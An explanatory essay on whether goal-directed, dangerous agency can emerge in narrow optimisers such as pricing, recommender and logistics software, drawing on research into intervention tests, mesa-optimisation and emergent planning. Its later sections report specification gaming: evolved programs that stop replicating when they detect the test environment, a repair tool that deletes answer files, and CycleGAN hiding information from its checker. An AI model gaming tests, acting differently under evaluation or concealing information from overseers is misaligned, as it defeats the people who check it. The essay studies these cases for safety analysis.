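# Could dangerous agency emerge in systems nobody built as general AI?

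## What would count as agency in a system built for one job?

A narrow system is software built or trained for one kind of task, such as setting prices or ranking videos. Agency here means the degree to which a system chooses its own means to an objective and acts on the world without a human step in between. It does not imply consciousness. Debate about dangerous agency in AI mostly concerns general-purpose models, usually large language models, but some narrow systems also find strategies that nobody programmed into them. Whether those strategies amount to agency depends on what agency requires, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

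Four kinds of narrow system matter most here. Trading and pricing algorithms observe market data such as rivals' prices and recent sales, control orders or prices, and are scored on profit or the cost of completing a trade. Recommender systems observe what a person has watched, clicked or bought, control which items that person sees and in what order, and are usually scored on clicks, viewing time or purchases. Logistics optimisers observe orders, stock and vehicle positions, control routes and loads, and aim for low cost and few late deliveries. Automated pipelines are chains of programs in which one program's output sets off the next, as when a fraud check freezes a bank account and the freeze triggers a letter. A pipeline observes the input to its first stage and controls whatever its last stage acts on. It often has no single score, because each stage has its own.

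### Rules, predictors and learners

Different kinds of program can do any of these jobs, and the kind of program matters more for agency than the job does. In a fixed-rule program, a programmer has written the response to each input, for example to order two hundred umbrellas when stock falls below fifty. A trained predictor fits a statistical model to past data and outputs a forecast, such as the chance that a person will click on a video. A separate rule then turns the forecasts into an action, such as showing the five videos most likely to be clicked.

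Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The program takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers compute from what happened next. The training then adjusts the program so that actions followed by more reward become more likely, without anyone specifying which action was right.

An action may cost reward now and bring more later, so designers also have to settle how much the future counts. The usual device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay. Training then pushes the program towards a large value of

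r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0, only the present step counts. If γ is 0.99, a reward 69 steps away still counts for half. For a trading program that acts once a second, 69 steps is a little over a minute. For a pricing program that acts once a day, it is about ten weeks. The planning horizon is how far into the future the rewards counted by a system reach, and it limits what the system can learn. A pricing program that counts only today's profit will not learn to give up money this week in order to discourage a rival next week. One with a ten-week horizon might.

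### Four characteristics

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line between agents and everything else. They name four characteristics that tend to raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that people give it without their specifying how.
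- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

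Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, whereas a more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. They count many factory robots as autonomous because the robots run for long periods without an operator, but not as agentic, because the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product in front of them.

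The definitions are easiest to grasp on particular machines. Take a household thermostat, a program that sells off a fund's large shareholding by a fixed formula (each minute, sell a tenth of the previous minute's trading volume until nothing remains), and a reinforcement learner that sets a shop's prices. Rough ratings would be these:

| | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
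|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low: the maker fixed the switching rule | High, but over one boiler | Fairly high: acts as if aiming at a temperature | None |
| Fixed-rule selling program | Low: the formula fixes every sale | High: orders reach the market unattended | Fairly high: acts as if aiming to finish the sale | Very low: it tracks what remains but does not look ahead |
| Learning pricing program | High: it has a list of allowed prices and a profit figure | High, if prices go live without approval | High: training pushes towards measured profit | Anything from none to long, depending on the horizon |

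Underspecification and planning separate the learner from the other two quite well. Goal-directedness hardly separates them, because of the words "as if". A thermostat acts as if it aimed at 20 degrees, and on a loose enough reading, a falling stone acts as if it aimed at the ground.

### The intentional stance and its formal descendants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career studying that "as if". In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. The person could take the physical stance and trace the state of the circuits, which would be possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. They could take the design stance and follow the program line by line, assuming it runs as written. Or they could take the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational player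 with certain information and goals, and predicting that it will make the best move for such a player. Dennett thought that only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess programs, even in 1971 and even for their designers. He added that taking this stance doesn't commit anyone to a view about the machine's consciousness or moral standing.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) raises an obvious objection to the intentional stance, which is that it works on everything, even a lectern. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett's answer was that this prediction adds nothing, since everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Anyone may adopt the stance towards anything, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

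Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a system in two rival ways: as a device, meaning a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, meaning something that optimises a stated function. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then compares the two. If G is the probability that the agent descriptions jointly gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device descriptions, then with even odds at the start

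P(agent) = G / (G + D).

So if the agent descriptions make a record of behaviour three times as probable as the device descriptions do, there is a 75% chance that the system is an agent. A stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls in a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The thermostat is a borderline case, since the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, looks more like an agent even though it only reacts to the current board, because a mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers and "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving about a grid with four coloured balloons. They weighed four possible goals against some 10¹⁴ possible reflex rules, and found that some paths looked more like an agent's and others more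 like a device's.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a quantity rather than a yes-or-no property. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The method models cheese-seekers at every level of competence, each as random as its success rate permits. It then compares how well the best-fitting model and a coin toss predict the mouse, scoring each by the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual choices. The mouse's goal-directedness is the model's score minus the coin's. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the model scores −0.50 and the coin −0.69, so its goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, and one that moves at random gets 0.

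In a larger grid, MacDermott and colleagues varied the size of the region that counted as the goal. As the task became easier, even perfect behaviour scored lower against the stated reward, because so many other policies would also have succeeded. Similarly, if a trading program makes money in a month when nearly everyone did, its profit is weak evidence of what it was optimising. The measure also depends heavily on which outcomes the analyst picks, since a program that always charges $10 is perfectly "directed" at charging $10. It describes behaviour only under the conditions observed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate interventions might separate true goals from ones that happen to fit, but they leave that to later work.

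### The intervention test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its test for agency on intervention. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe exactly is the best possible rock for stopping the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's approach considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake a lucky fit for a purpose.

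They also use the example of a mouse, which chooses left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If that probability drops to 0.1, a mouse that keeps choosing right finds the cheese only 30% of the time, while one that learns of the change and switches to the left still finds it 70% of the time.

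The intervention test applies this to software. Testers change how actions lead to payoffs, let the system adapt, and see whether its behaviour shifts to keep the payoff. Behaviour that passes is goal-directed, meaning that it adapts to changing circumstances to keep producing an outcome. An invented example shows how the test works and how it can mislead. A shop can charge $10 or $14 for an item that costs it $2. It sells 100 a day at $10 and 60 a day at $14. One pricing program is a reinforcement learner whose reward is daily profit. Another always charges cost plus $8.

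| | Daily profit at $10 | Daily profit at $14 | Learner settles on | Fixed rule charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $800 | $720 | $10 | $10 |
| Cost rises to $6 | $400 | $480 | $14 | $14 |
| Then sales at $14 fall to 40 | $400 | $320 | $10 | $14 |

At the start, nobody could tell the programs apart by their prices. Raising the cost doesn't help either, because the fixed rule takes only cost into account and happens to set the profitable price. The learner passes only the fixed rule's missing test, the change in demand, while the rule fails and loses $80 a day for as long as it runs. A single intervention is therefore weak evidence, and a good one changes a link between action and payoff that no simple rule would already cover. Interventions can also show which payoff a system is tracking. If the learner's reward had been revenue, it would have kept its price at $10 when the cost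 rose, because $1,000 of daily sales is more than $840.

The change has to last, because the test allows the system time to adapt. Whether a system passes can therefore depend on what we count as part of it. Kenton and colleagues point out that if someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before, so the thermostat fails. The thermostat and its designers, taken together, would pass, because the designers would have built a different one. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning the training process adapts, but the policy stops adapting once training ends and it is frozen. So whether a deployed narrow system passes depends largely on whether its owner keeps retraining it on fresh data. A recommender that its engineers retrain every night might pass, but only if the retraining counts as part of the system.

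*Discovering Agents* includes a recommender among its worked examples. Earlier researchers had proposed scoring such a system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to shift the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on how the model was built. If engineers fitted it to past users' behaviour, as is common, then a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, which changes what the recommender learns to show. On that reading, the system does influence people in a goal-directed way.

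Strategic behaviour is goal-directed behaviour that also takes account of how other people or programs will respond, so one can test for it by changing those responses. If a rival shop that used to match every price cut stops doing so, and the learner then starts cutting prices, the learner's earlier restraint depended on the rival's reaction.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can judge objectively whether a system is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the judgment always depends on prior choices about where the system ends, which variables count as causes, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) extends the doubt from behaviour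 to internal states, since interpreting those also requires assumptions. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents can be told apart from non-agents even in principle.

This seems right, and Kenton and colleagues concede that their own method depends on the choice of variables. But it is less of a problem for narrow systems than for minds in general. The owner of a pricing program can usually say where the program stops and what number it was trained on, and a tester who states both has fixed most of the frame. The result is then a claim that another tester can check, such as "this program, with weekly retraining, tracks profit under these changes". Abel and colleagues also note that behaviour doesn't settle what the underlying reward is when nobody intervenes, which is a reason to intervene. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) argues similarly that AI agents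 in general should be tested as behavioural scientists test other behaving systems, by disturbing what they do as well as measuring how well they perform.

Behavioural tests probably become less reliable as systems become more capable. The reason, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), is that a system with the wrong objective may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. To do this, the system would need something like an understanding of what the testers want. A program whose only inputs are costs and sales figures has no way to acquire that understanding.

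### The dispute over the word

Rainer Rehak, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, rejects the vocabulary of agency for AI systems. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), he argues that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems, he says, get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically except where developers have built in some randomness. He applies this to high-frequency trading, attributing its crashes to complex randomness or error. He worries most that talk of agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and run these systems for their own purposes.

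van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, share part of this view without requiring consciousness. An agent for them is something that things can be "up to". It is not up to AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, whether it predicts protein shapes or by what method it learns to. They leave room for artificial agents, provided that both the actions and the goals of the system depend on its own history. A learning pricing program would get halfway. Its prices come out of its own record of sales, but its goal stays where the designers put it.

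Chan and colleagues agree with the critics that humans remain responsible, but they think a system can still be called agentic. Doing so, they write, "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They draw on the principal-agent relation in economics, where one party delegates a task to another without dictating how to do it. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee made choices. They also warn that people who think software cannot have agency will not recognise when they are handing over their own agency.

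Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency". If agency requires consciousness, no pricing program has it, and the thin sense that Chan and colleagues use is consistent with that. Determinism is irrelevant to agency in the thin sense, as Dennett held in 1971. An external purpose doesn't settle much either, since a salesman's target also comes from outside and his manager still has to watch how he meets it. Rehak's claim that outcomes are mainly the result of design decisions is more substantial, because it is partly a claim of fact. It holds for the fixed-rule selling program. For a reinforcement learner, it holds for the reward, the horizon and the list of permitted actions, but the designers may discover the resulting strategy only afterwards.

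Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) argue in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that how far a system pursues goals in an organised way depends on choices such as how long its memory lasts, how deeply it plans and how freely it can use tools. If so, designers can in principle increase or reduce a system's agency, and they can still be held responsible for the level they chose.

### What "dangerous" adds

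Agency describes how a system gets results, while danger depends on what those results do to people and how many people they reach. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) ranks harm by severity, starting with individual and local harm, such as a biased hiring program or a failure that disrupts one city's traffic. Catastrophic harm affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Existential harm is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

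Either property can occur without the other. A reinforcement learner that runs the heating in one building may pass every intervention test and pose no risk beyond a higher gas bill. The fixed-rule selling program fails the test, yet it could do a great deal of harm in an afternoon if its holding were large enough and investors were nervous. For agency itself to be dangerous, the system's objective has to conflict with what people need, its actions have to reach far enough to matter, and it has to adapt to ordinary remedies by finding another harmful route when somebody blocks one. For agency to cause a catastrophe, the system would probably also need strategic awareness, which is a model of the world good enough to represent its own operators, power over them and the means of getting it. A shop's pricing program gets no such awareness from its reward, but it can keep finding new ways to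 overcharge after its owner or a regulator has blocked the first.

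## How could goal-directed behaviour arise if nobody designed it?

Researchers have proposed several ways software could come to pursue an outcome by means that no programmer chose. Some operate during training, and others through firms that buy software, keep what works and drop the rest. Some require much more capable software than others, so they don't all apply equally to narrow systems.

### Trial and error finds a means nobody planned

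Suppose a delivery company uses a program to decide which orders to accept. The company scores the program on its on-time rate, the share of accepted orders that arrive on time. Of the 1,000 orders that come in each day, 900 are easy and have a 98% chance of arriving on time, while the other 100 go to remote addresses and have only a 50% chance.

| Policy | Orders accepted | Arrive on time | Score |
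|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 932 | 93.2% |
| Refuse the hard orders | 900 | 882 | 98.0% |

Refusing the hard orders improves the score but delivers 50 fewer parcels on time. This is specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

The program can learn to refuse hard orders without any concept of an awkward customer. Suppose it starts by accepting every order and occasionally refuses one at random, as reinforcement learners do to explore. Refusing one hard order raises the expected score by about 0.04 percentage points, and refusing one easy order lowers it by about 0.005. Over many thousands of trials, these tiny differences make the program more likely to refuse orders for remote addresses and less likely to refuse the rest. Refusing any order with a below-average chance of success raises the average, which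 can then leave other orders below it. If the easy orders also varied a little, the program could therefore go on to refuse the less easy ones and end up accepting only the very safest.

Learning to refuse hard orders requires four things, none of which is a form of intelligence: the program must be able to refuse orders, its score must leave out refused orders, some input (such as distance) must distinguish hard orders from easy ones, and there must be enough experimentation to show that refusing the hard ones raises the score.

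The company could correct its badly chosen score by counting refusals as failures. Accepting everything would still score 93.2%, while refusing the hard orders would score only 88.2%, so a retrained program would accept them again. The program and its retraining, taken together, would therefore pass the intervention test, since the behaviour would change to keep the payoff. But this fix only stops the program from raising its score by refusing orders. If it can also set the promised delivery date, it may learn to quote remote customers three weeks. The program is limited mainly by its list of permitted actions, because trial and error can't find a method that the program has no way to try.

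### Training produces a model that does its own searching

In the dispatcher, training does all the searching. The finished program could be a table that lists "refuse" beside remote addresses. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when training would instead produce a model that does its own searching. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A trained model that is an optimiser is called a "mesa-optimiser", from the Greek for "below", because it sits below the training process that produced it.

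Such a model would have its own objective, which nobody would have written down. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the program might skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

Their argument for why training would ever produce a searcher is about where effort pays. They measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Let P be the effort available in training, N the number of different situations that each need their own policy, x the searching the model does for itself in each situation, and f(x) the training effort needed to build a model that can search that much. The effort that reaches each situation is then

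(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Training must spread its tuning over all N situations, while the model's own search applies entirely to the situation at hand. Suppose, for illustration, that training has P = 10,000 bits of optimisation to spend, and that giving the model x bits of internal search uses up f(x) = x² of them. With 2 situations, the best amount of internal search is 1 bit, which raises the total optimisation per situation only from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 100 situations, the best amount is 50 bits, and the total rises from 100 to 125. With 200, the total doubles from 50 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it predicts that training will favour learned search on varied tasks and not on repetitive ones.

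Hubinger and colleagues expect other conditions to matter too. Memory makes learned search more likely, because a search has to store intermediate results. So does pressure towards short programs, since a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. A tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be an optimiser in their sense. That rules out the simplest form of Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They also suggest restricting the task to make learned search less likely, which is a point in favour of narrow systems.

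*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) suggested that learned optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The best evidence since then comes from a small neural network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied this network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It had three layers and some memory, and it played on an eight-by-eight board. It learned by trial and error alone, and its designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of how the game responds to moves.

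Bush and colleagues first checked whether the network's internal activity contained information about its future moves. They fitted simple linear formulas to that activity, square by square. These formulas predicted where the player would step and which way boxes would move far better than formulas fitted to the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before playing, the routes improved, as would be expected if it were using the time to search.

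Next, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could take a short path or a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then changed the network's internal activity, inserting the pattern for "never step here" along the short path and a pattern pointing towards the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the network solved the level by the long path 90% to 99% of the time, compared with 28% to 34% when they inserted random patterns of similar strength. The same method applied to box routes worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns. So the plans were steering the network's behaviour and were not just a by-product of it.

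In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out how a network of this kind plans. Certain channels of its memory hold planned moves. Learned connections extend these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values spread back along a blocked route, erase its last few steps and let another route form, which is a form of backtracking that nobody programmed.

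A small model trained for one task can therefore learn to plan. This matters for the intervention test, because a frozen network that plans can still find new ways to reach its goal without retraining. Bush and colleagues show their network forming plans in levels where walls appear and disappear. It can't take on a new goal, though, because if the experimenters began to reward boxes left off the targets, the frozen network would get no information about the change.

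It is less clear how far this carries over to commercial systems. Sokoban suits learned search unusually well because every level is a new puzzle and the whole board is visible, and this network trained on 250 million steps. Learned search is also plausible in a network that learns in simulation to route robots around a warehouse, but not in a shop's pricing program that looks up a dozen prices in a table. Many narrow systems also have to answer fast, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour rules of thumb over search. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

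The Sokoban work shows that search can arise without anyone designing it, which is only half of the original worry. It is not evidence that a model will search for something other than what its training rewarded, and the red-door case remains a thought experiment here.

### Commercial pressure turns advice into action

Software can also become more agentic because its owners stop checking it. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of what he called "tool AI", used Google Maps as his example. The program works out the best route and displays it, and a person decides whether to drive it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate calculating from acting, so people could keep the second step for themselves.

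Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AI systems built as tools won't stay that way, partly because human oversight slows them down. If a human takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore become at most twice as fast, while a rival without an overseer doesn't have this limit. People also get worse at checking software as they come to rely on it, until they introduce more errors than they catch. Branwen reports that this happened in "advanced chess", where human players worked with chess programs and, from about 2007, increasingly lost through their own mistakes.

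Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at its job, because it can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in recorded human games, and it became superhuman only after it played against itself. YouTube made a similar change when it switched from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning.

Drexler (2019) makes the main contrary case in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that customers want services, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and that many separate task-focused systems can supply them without any single, self-directed agent. He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a person can pick one quickly if need be. But he makes an exception for fast, tactical work such as missile guidance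 and financial trading, where he expects speed and quality to favour direct control by AI.

So the two hardly disagree about narrow systems such as high-frequency trading and video feeds, where nobody could approve each order or each item in a billion feeds. Their dispute is about broad agents that would run a company or a research programme. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise expect systems that act and adapt on their own to outcompete those with humans in the loop. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to autonomous systems.

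A better objection is that removing the human doesn't by itself create a goal. In the terms of Chan and colleagues, it raises directness of impact but doesn't change goal-directedness. A fixed formula that used to suggest sales to a trader and now executes them is more dangerous, but it still fails the intervention test. Commercial pressure produces goal-directed behaviour only when the firm also replaces the formula with a learner, as YouTube did. Someone has to decide to make that replacement, even if the learner's later behaviour is unplanned.

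Even a tool that only gives advice can affect the world. Branwen points out that drivers change the traffic by following the routes they receive, an effect that matters more for recommender systems. A separate essay, *Tools want to become agents*, argues that if someone asks a very capable planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with their resources, the best plan may be to let the tool act, since it is one of those resources. This argument applies only to a planner that includes itself in its model of the world, which a route finder does not.

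### Planning appears as a by-product of sophistication

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers why anyone should expect AI systems to be agentic planners, which make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives on the basis of a model of the world. Carlsmith asks the same about strategic awareness and gives three reasons to expect both:

- They are useful. Selling a product or running an experiment seems to require choosing actions by their likely results, in situations too new for trial and error.
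- They may come with the cheapest available technique. The most efficient way to automate many jobs could be to train one broad planner and then adapt it to each, even if some of the jobs need no planning.
- They may be by-products. A system under enough pressure to do something else well, such as predicting text, might develop internal planning that its designers neither intended nor noticed.

Only the third argument, that planning could arise as a by-product, directly addresses undesigned behaviour. Carlsmith relies mainly on the usefulness of planning instead, and would take substantial comfort from learning that systems that plan have no special advantage. But if planning is useful, engineers will mostly build it in on purpose. The by-product argument also depends partly on the usefulness argument, since undesigned planning should arise mainly where it helps with the task.

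Carlsmith also makes much of the case against this. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning, and specialised systems may need less of it. His impression is that people have often been wrong when they predicted that a machine must have some human capacity because humans use it for the same task. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 managed with very little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that many people would have expected them to need. It was also unclear whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, planned ahead in the relevant sense or only behaved as if it did.

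The Sokoban network learned to plan without being designed to, so the by-product argument can't be dismissed for narrow systems. Strategic awareness seems less likely to arise this way. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo as an agentic planner (its designers built the planning in) but not as strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the Go board. He notes that training on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system from learning about its own situation. A program that is given only stock levels and delivery times has no comparable source of information, so more optimisation would probably just make it better at planning stock and deliveries.

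### Firms keep and copy whatever earns most

The last mechanism needs no learning inside the software. Suppose a tenth of the firms in a market use a fixed pricing rule with an unusual feature, such as a refusal to undercut one particular rival, and the rest use a rule without it. The feature happens to raise profits. Each quarter some firms switch to whichever rule has earned more elsewhere, so the odds that a given firm uses the unusual rule rise by a fifth. After three years about half the firms use it, and after six years about 90% do, perhaps without any manager finding out why it raises profits.

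Evolution produced goal-directed behaviour without a designer. Hubinger and colleagues note that most organisms, including plants, aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out responses that selection has favoured, while animals with nervous systems can also work things out for themselves. Selection among fixed rules in a market would produce software that, like plants, can't look for another way when conditions change, even if it is good at making money.

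Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of AI systems, because the way people choose and use such systems can favour undesirable behaviour. Drexler finds the same process more reassuring, because versions of a system compete during development to do well on a bounded task, and developers set aside the ones that do badly. That reassurance depends on how success is measured, however. A firm that keeps whichever systems earn most is selecting for making money, and Drexler himself names systems that maximise money as a particularly difficult problem. He also warns that linked services could come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

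For selection to work, rules have to differ, firms have to copy the successful ones fairly faithfully, and differences in profit have to come from the rules. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because profits are noisy and a rule may spread through luck alone. Selection is also slow compared with a learner that updates every night, and markets may change before it has much effect. To show that selection had shaped a real market, an investigator would need to know which programs firms tried, dropped and kept, and firms have little reason to publish that information.

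Here too, the goal-directedness belongs to a larger system than the program. If someone changes which rules are profitable, the mix of rules will shift over a few years to restore profits. A tester who examined any one program would find a fixed rule that fails the intervention test, just as the thermostat does without its designers. Regulators who inspect programs one at a time could therefore miss the pattern.

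### Which of these need general competence

Trial and error on a badly chosen score can produce goal-directed behaviour without general competence, and so can selection by firms. The training or copying produces the behaviour, so the program itself can be as simple as a table or a formula. Commercial pressure to remove human checks doesn't require general competence either, at least for fast, repetitive decisions, where a narrow system is often the better choice. Learned planning requires a varied task, a model with some memory and a lot of practice, all of which a narrow system can have. Planning that covers people, institutions and the system's own position among them requires general competence, or at least broad knowledge of the world. Carlsmith's argument about strategic awareness depends on this, as does the idea of a tool that recommends its own use as an agent.

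## What have narrow optimisers done that their builders did not expect?

The delivery program that learned to refuse hard orders is a made-up example, but researchers have recorded many real surprises of the same kind. The best-documented cases come from laboratories, where someone could examine the system afterwards or run it again. Commercial systems that order stock, match drivers and cool buildings have produced much milder surprises.

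### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who breed computer programs. The computer copies programs with random mutations, and the more successful copies multiply. One account is from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, whose "digital organisms" were small programs that copied themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster.

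Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, without faster replication confounding the results. He set the system to pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates should have stayed level, but after a while they began to rise.

Replication rates had kept rising because the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Mutants had appeared that stopped replicating whenever they received those inputs. The system detected no improvement and kept them, and back in the main population they replicated faster than their parents had. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the helpful tasks at random. One that did a task half the time had a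 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

Changing the test inputs changed which behaviour escaped deletion, and the population shifted accordingly. The population, together with mutation and selection, therefore passes the intervention test, at least for that change, but a single organism does not because it is a fixed program. In this respect the case resembles firms that copy whichever pricing rule earns most.

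It also qualifies the earlier point that gaming a test requires some understanding of the testers, because these organisms understood nothing. A recognisable test and a rule that deleted whatever failed it were enough. A company that repeatedly retrained a pricing program until it passed the same audit, run on the same data, could in principle produce a program that games the audit in a similar way.

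Not every story in the collection involves a learned strategy. GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty software by breeding variants of it, scored variants by comparing their output with target answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring program gave perfect marks to that variant and all its rivals. Because the rivals gained just as much, selection could not have favoured the deletion, so this looks like an accident that exposed a fault in the scoring. GenProg's "repair" of a sorting program is a better example of specification gaming. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg's version passed by always returning an empty list.

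### Shortcuts through hardware and images

Paul Layzell wanted to breed an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and without the capacitors that normally set the timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how a computer set the switches that connected the transistors on a real circuit board, measured the output and bred new designs from the best ones. Designs scored higher for a steady frequency near 25 kHz. They also scored higher for a strong signal, even if it was only noise, because oscillation was too unlikely to arise by chance. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

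An oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits weren't oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as part of their wiring, and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Only the breeding process could adapt, so the finished circuits failed under these accidental interventions.

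CycleGAN is a pair of neural networks that turn one kind of image into another and back again. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. If F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns a map into a photograph, training tries to make

‖G(F(x)) − x‖

small, so that the rebuilt photograph matches the original. Meanwhile, two further networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes the generated map to look like a real map. These demands conflict, because a map leaves out most of what a photograph contains.

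Chu and colleagues noticed that a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed only solid grey there. When they increased the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in the map. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction nearly as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

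These checks located the information but did not test an intervention, because the networks had no chance to adapt. A proper test would continue training with every map compressed, to see whether the networks developed a code that survives compression. Chu and colleagues propose another change, adding an image channel that could store the details openly, which should reduce the pressure to conceal them.

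The training explains why the system hid the dots, without assuming that it wished to deceive. Visible dots would have made the map look fake, and missing dots would have spoiled the photograph, so training produced dots too faint to see. Ofria's organisms arose in much the same way. In both cases the system was penalised only for what a checker could detect, which favoured versions of the same behaviour that the checker missed.

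### Games with opponents

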